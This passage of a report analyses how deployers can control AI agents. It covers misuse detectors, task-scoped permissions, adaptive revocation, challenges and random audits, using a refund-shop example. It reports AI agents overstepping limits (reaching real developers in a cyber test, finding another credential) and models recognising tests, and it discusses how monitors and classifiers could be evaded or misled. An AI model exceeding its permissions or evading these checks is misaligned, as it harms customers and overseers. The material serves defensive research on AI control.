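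A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had thought it could hurt someone. But models also make such statements outside tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found reasoning about simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. AISI therefore advises testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

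How much a clean result shows also depends on the number of runs. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The chance could be higher because AISI used each scenario three times. A shop that processes 10,000 refunds a day would care about rates much lower than 1%.

### One bad run in 10,000

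Serious misuse is probably rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad. A detector has a sensitivity of 99%, so it flags 99 of every 100 bad runs, and a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags one of every 100 good ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. In a million runs, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. A shop with 10,000 refunds a day would get about 101 alarms, nearly all of them false. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than eight hours.

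A second detector could help. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about half of the alarms that both raised would be correct. But two monitors that read the same reasoning text may make the same mistakes, and the reasoning in the PyPI incident could mislead both. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as the delivery record or unusual network traffic, through which AISI discovered its own incident.

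A search for rare incidents can involve hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four incidents. To look for others, Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as serious. That is about one run for every 1.3 million records Claude reviewed, although the initial scan looked for internet access, not misuse. AISI has also searched its past tests, and had scanned about 40,000 records when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

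Nobody knows how many bad runs such searches miss, because counting them would require another way to find them. The 99% in the example is therefore hard to verify. Developers usually measure a detector's sensitivity on cases they built or already know about, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If the detector caught only half the real cases, the number of alarms would hardly change, since almost all of them are false.

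The shop's response to an alarm matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If the shop cut the agent's access after every alarm, it would interrupt about 100 honest refunds for each bad one it caught.

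## Changing permissions by task or on evidence instead of by the clock

A timer changes an agent's permissions regardless of what the agent is doing. A deployer can instead change them when a new task starts, which doesn't require detecting misuse, or when something suggests misuse, though some of those alarms will be false.

### Permissions for one task at a time

With task-scoped permissions, a deployer chooses an agent's permissions for one task and withdraws them when the task ends. Companies already do something similar for their administrators, called just-in-time access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines this as granting access when a specific task needs it and revoking it automatically on completion. The aim is "zero standing privilege", meaning that an agent holds no access between tasks.

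Existing just-in-time products usually rely on a person or a fixed workflow to approve each request. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes choosing an agent's permissions from the text of its task. Companies give employees permissions by role because choosing new ones for every task would take too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can choose the agent's permissions quickly and cheaply.

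Suppose 80% of the shop's customers ask where their order is and 20% want a refund. The refund agent needs the payment system only for refunds, so with task-scoped permissions it can make payments in 20% of its tasks. Rotating grants so that payments were available 20% of the time would reduce this part of its exposure just as much, but it would block 80% of honest refunds at the first attempt. Task scoping would block none of them, as long as the program chose the right permissions for each task.

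In Noyan's design, an agent gets a permission only if it passes three filters:

- The role ceiling is the most that a department's agents may ever hold. For example, an engineering agent may query the database and a legal agent may not.
- A classifier, here a small language model, predicts which permissions the task needs. If someone asks an engineering agent to summarise a page of the company's wiki, it gets permission to read the wiki and none of the twelve other permissions under its ceiling.
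- Banned combinations remove a permission when two together would be dangerous. An agent that can read the database and also send web requests could copy data out of the company.

The agent has no say in this, because a dishonest one would ask for everything.

### Results on 100 test tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the design on synthetic data. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees in six departments of an invented software company might make. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15. A single reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model on 20. After rechecking those 20, the reviewer attributed 10 to human error and 8 to model error, and left 2 undecided.

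Writing the tasks also exposed mistakes in the role ceilings. In 46 cases, a plausible task needed a permission that the ceiling ruled out. Finance staff, for instance, had no access to the issue tracker. Noyan revised the ceilings and the company's written policy, generated the tasks again, and found three such cases. An organization that wrote its ceilings from job descriptions alone would probably make similar mistakes.

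Noyan measured exposure by giving each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total weight of 31. The classifier learned from 500 tasks, and the table shows the results on the other 100.

| Method | Average permissions left | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 11.45 | 27.9% | 2% |
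| Classifier alone | 2.41 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 2.39 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, classifier and banned combinations | 2.39 | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounts for almost all of the reduction in exposure. Adding the ceiling reduces exposure by another 0.2 percentage points, but only by removing permissions that two tasks needed. Such mistakes improve the exposure score, and a system that withheld every permission would score 100%, so the exposure figures mean little without the last column. The full system scores 84.4% but under-grants 23% of tasks, compared with 21% for the classifier alone. With only 100 test tasks, the classifier's true under-granting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

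Noyan set two conditions for deployment in advance. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be under-granted, meaning they lost a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks need, had to average at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions. None of the settings met both. The strictest raised precision to 0.941 but under-granted 27% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that Noyan tried as the classifier, under-granted only 11% at its standard setting but gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need. Using a fixed list to decide who may email outsiders reduced the smaller model's under-grants from 21% to 18%.

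### The same disruption from random withdrawal

A deployer could also reduce exposure by withdrawing permissions at random, as grant rotation does. Suppose each permission is missing with probability p, independently of the others, and a task needs k permissions. Then

chance that the task keeps all it needs = (1 − p)ᵏ.

If every task needs two permissions and the deployer accepts that 21% of tasks will lose at least one, then (1 − p)² = 0.79, where p is the probability that a given permission is missing, so p is about 11%. Since p is the same for every permission, random withdrawal also removes an average of 11% of the weighted exposure, whatever the weights.

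The tasks in Noyan's data need slightly more than two permissions on average. The classifier left 2.41 per task, and its mistaken grants and mistaken removals roughly cancel out if most under-granted tasks lost just one permission. That gives an average need of about 2.4, so

p = 1 − 0.79^(1/2.4) ≈ 9%.

For the same share of disrupted tasks, the classifier removes 84% of the exposure, compared with 9% for random withdrawal. Removing 84% at random would leave only about one task in 100 with every permission it needed. The comparison is fairer if random withdrawal starts from the role ceiling, but the two together would still remove only about 35% of the exposure.

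The calculation assumes that every task needs the average number of permissions. The number actually varies, which helps random withdrawal slightly because the failures fall more heavily on tasks that need many permissions. For an even mix of tasks that need one permission and tasks that need four, the difference is less than one percentage point. A deployer could do much better by withdrawing dangerous permissions that tasks rarely need, but that requires some knowledge of the tasks, which is the classifier's advantage.

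### Who writes the task description

Noyan warns that an attacker who can influence a task's description may get the classifier to grant more than the task needs, up to the role ceiling minus any banned combinations. The evaluation didn't test this because it included only honest tasks.

The risk is greater for the shop, whose tasks come from customers, than for the invented company, where employees write them. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund doesn't need to trick the classifier, because handling a complaint about a double charge requires the payment system. If the refund agent can open complaints or pass work to helper agents, it can also write task descriptions. The earlier rule that requires a recorded double charge would help here too.

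The banned combinations are supposed to limit the damage when the classifier fails. They had no effect in the main test, because the classifier never granted a banned pair. Noyan also tested them without the classifier, on all 600 tasks. The bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted exposure under three departments' ceilings and none under the other three. In the three affected departments, they also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks.

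Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the banned pair, so their failures were avoidable. Noyan suggests leaving both permissions in place and refusing the second only when the agent tries to use it, much as Muruaga's gate does, but hasn't tested this.

Another difficulty is that a task can grow. A customer asks where her kettle is, and the agent discovers that the shop charged her twice. It now needs access to the payment system, which it didn't need for the original question. The shop could run the classifier again on an updated description, but the update would come from the agent or from something the agent had read, which an attacker might have written. Otherwise the shop has to leave the customer waiting or grant access to the payment system for every delivery question in case one turns into a refund.

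Noyan's main argument for the design is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever it is. The argument fails if the agent can find another credential, as an agent at PocketOS reportedly did.

### Policies that respond to misuse

Noyan's system can also run without blocking anything. The agent keeps every permission under its role ceiling, and the system records each call it would otherwise have refused. No honest task fails, and a call that doesn't fit the task becomes evidence of possible misuse. This evidence is weak because honest tasks can produce it too. If the shop's tasks resembled the test data, 23% of honest tasks would need a call the system considered out of scope, so with 10,000 tasks a day, about 2,300 honest ones would set off a warning.

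In self-adaptive authorisation, a system changes its own access rules in response to such evidence. Montrieux and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a resource outside working hours and then abuses the access. A static system checks only whether the person has the right to open it. A dynamic system applies a separate rule for that time of day. A self-adaptive system can write a new rule or revoke the person's rights once it detects the abuse.

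The system repeatedly monitors how people use their access, analyses the records for signs of misuse, plans a policy change and carries it out. According to the University of Kent's *Self-Adaptive Authorization*, a quick automatic change limits the damage while people investigate and decide on a permanent response. Montrieux and colleagues caution that administrators without a complete view of who has access may make changes that do more harm than the abuse; an automatic controller could make the same mistake faster.

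Testing such a system against insiders is hard. In *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures Through Gamification*, Bailey and de Lemos used a game to evaluate theirs because they considered simulated misbehaviour too limited.

Rauf (2020), in *Bio-Inspired Cyber Security and Threat Analytics*, a doctoral thesis, gives a detailed design for employees. A program turns each person's logs into a profile of what they do and when, then measures how far new activity departs from it. The threat that a person poses to a particular resource is

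threat = likelihood of abnormal behaviour × harm if someone compromises the resource.

When the threat reaches a set threshold, a solver searches for a policy that denies the person access to that resource. If it finds no safe policy, the system denies all requests.

Rauf tested detection and policy changes separately. The detection test used CERT's synthetic logs of 1,000 employees, but covered only one of the five attack scenarios and one employee's profile. In that scenario, someone starts logging in at odd hours, using a removable drive and uploading data to a malicious website. The best detector was about 98% accurate with two to four weeks of logs, and 92% with five. To test the policy changes, Rauf raised the threat value by hand, and the system switched to another of its 62 policies. The solver took about 0.15 seconds on average to find a suitable policy.

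These results may not carry over to a refund agent. The employee's behaviour changed in several obvious ways at once, whereas a fraudulent refund looks much like the agent's normal work.

### One warning, from detection to revocation

Suppose the refund agent starts paying $60 every ten seconds to customer accounts that all share one card. Using Rauf's formula and the weights from the earlier example (3 for the database, 5 for payments and 2 for email), the shop could respond as follows:

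1. The gate logs each payment. After the third, a detector notices the shared card and puts the likelihood of misuse at 0.3.
2. The controller multiplies this by the weights. The threat is 0.9 for the database, 1.5 for payments and 0.6 for email.
3. The shop has set the threshold at 1, so only payments exceed it. The solver picks a policy that withdraws the payment permission and leaves the other two.
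4. The gate loads the new policy and refuses the fourth payment.
5. A clerk looks into the accounts. If a family simply shares a card, the clerk restores the permission. If not, the shop keeps it withdrawn and investigates the agent.

The shop loses $180. If the permission were in a cloud service that took two minutes to apply the change, the agent could make 12 more payments, and the loss would rise to $900. If the shop waited 15 minutes for a person to investigate first, roughly the time Rauf estimates a trained analyst needs, it would lose $5,580.

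The response is also narrower than a full suspension. The agent can still answer delivery questions while the clerk investigates, although all legitimate refunds have to wait. At a likelihood of 0.4, the agent would also lose access to the database.

This method always allows some harm first, because the warning depends on payments that the agent has already made. It would not have stopped a deletion that took a single command. To prevent harm on the first call, the gate has to hold the call while it checks evidence such as the agent's reasoning text or the output of a probe, both of which have limitations.

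### Google's challenges and containments

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for its own access control, which combines fixed policies that always apply with an AI system that runs checks at the moment of access and can add restrictions. The system prepares much of its information in advance, such as who works on which project and how sensitive each document is, so most checks don't slow people down. A slower analysis of a longer record of activity can take minutes.

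When a request looks risky, the system can issue a challenge or a containment. In a challenge, it asks for more information before deciding, for example by having the user touch a security key, explain the request or get a manager's approval. A containment revokes some or all of the user's access and lasts longer than a challenge. In some cases, only the security team can lift it, possibly after interviewing the user and their manager.

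Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with an agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older system would allow this, because both the agent and the employee who prompted it have valid identities and approved machines. The new system also takes into account that the employee handles only financial services accounts in the north-east, has recently tried to open other unrelated material, and has no assignment that requires the document.

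The system challenges the employee to confirm that they intended the agent's request, and then to get approval from the team that owns the document. In the example, the employee fails, and the system contains them based on a slower analysis of their recent activity.

The containment applies to the employee, which makes sense if the employee was using the agent to steal data. If the agent had acted on its own, restricting one employee would leave it free to do the same while working for other employees. The shop would have to decide whether a warning concerns the customer, the agent or both.

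Challenges are also harder to use when no employee is behind the request. The refund agent can't touch a security key, and it can write a plausible explanation for a fraudulent refund as easily as for an honest one. The shop could send the challenge to a clerk, but clerks who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully. *Beyond Zero* describes a vision and has no measurements of how often the system would challenge honest users or miss dishonest ones.

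Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a way to send fewer requests to a person. A program would score each request on the sensitivity of the data, whether the action can be undone, how unusual it is for that agent, and how well it fits the task. If the score is high, a separate model compares the request with the task. If the request fits, the system logs it for later review. Otherwise, the system refuses it or passes it to a person. The separate model must not share the agent's context, because a hidden instruction that hijacked the agent could mislead that model too. Kurtz and Krawiecka say the design still needs testing. They also note that attackers can flood human reviewers with requests.

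### Harm within the task

Even perfect scoping leaves the agent with the permissions its task needs. In Noyan's test, the classifier left an average exposure weight of 4.89 per task, of which only 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need. The other 89% was necessary for the work. A perfect classifier could have removed only about 85% of the original exposure, only slightly more than this one did.

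When the refund agent handles a complaint about a double charge, it needs the order database, the payment system and the mailbox, so scoping removes no permissions and the exposure stays at 10. An agent that wanted to make a fraudulent payment would have to wait for a task that came with the payment permission, which would be the fifth task on average if one task in five is a refund.

Narrower permissions would reduce what the agent could do then. For this one task, the gate could allow a single payment of up to $60 to the card that paid for the kettle, so the agent could not use the kettle complaint to refund a television. Noyan also concludes that the 15 permissions were too broad. Reading the database accounted for 34% of the weighted exposure that the classifier granted unnecessarily, and Noyan suggests splitting that permission by how sensitive the data are.

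Even such a narrow permission would allow a fraudulent $60 refund for the kettle. To detect the fraud, the shop would still need information from another source, such as the courier's confirmation of delivery.

### Random checks

Getting that fact takes time, so the shop can check only some refunds by hand, and choosing them at random can help. If staff always checked the first 100 refunds of the day, an agent that learned this would send fraudulent ones in the afternoon. Takashita's warning about defenders who watch only part of a cycle depends on the adversary being able to choose when to act, but choosing the time doesn't help an agent avoid random checks.

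If staff check a share c of refunds at random, and a check always detects fraud, then

chance of catching at least one of n fraudulent refunds = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

Suppose the shop processes 10,000 refunds a day and checks 1% of them. At five minutes each, those 100 checks take just over eight hours. An agent that sends 20 fraudulent refunds has an 18% chance of being caught, and one that sends 100 has a 63% chance. Random checks are also much easier on honest customers than random permissions are. A customer whose refund is checked waits while a clerk phones the courier, and everyone else gets paid immediately.

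However, random checks miss most individual frauds. If staff checked 1% of refunds, the agent would make an average of 100 fraudulent payments before a check caught one, a loss of $6,000 at $60 each. Checking 5% would reduce this to 20 payments, or $1,200, but take about 42 hours of staff time a day. A 1% check would also miss a single large fraudulent payment 99 times out of 100.

A fixed rule is better for large payments. If staff check every refund above $500, no large fraud gets through unchecked, and knowing the rule only gives the agent a reason to stay below the limit. Random checks can cover the smaller refunds. The shop could also check suspicious refunds more often, as long as every refund has some chance of being checked.

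A caught fraud must also have consequences, as it did for attackers who ran into Qian and colleagues' moving detectors. A shop that blocked only the fraudulent refund and let the agent continue would recover $60. If it also withdrew the payment permission and reviewed the agent's earlier refunds, a single random check could end the whole series of frauds.
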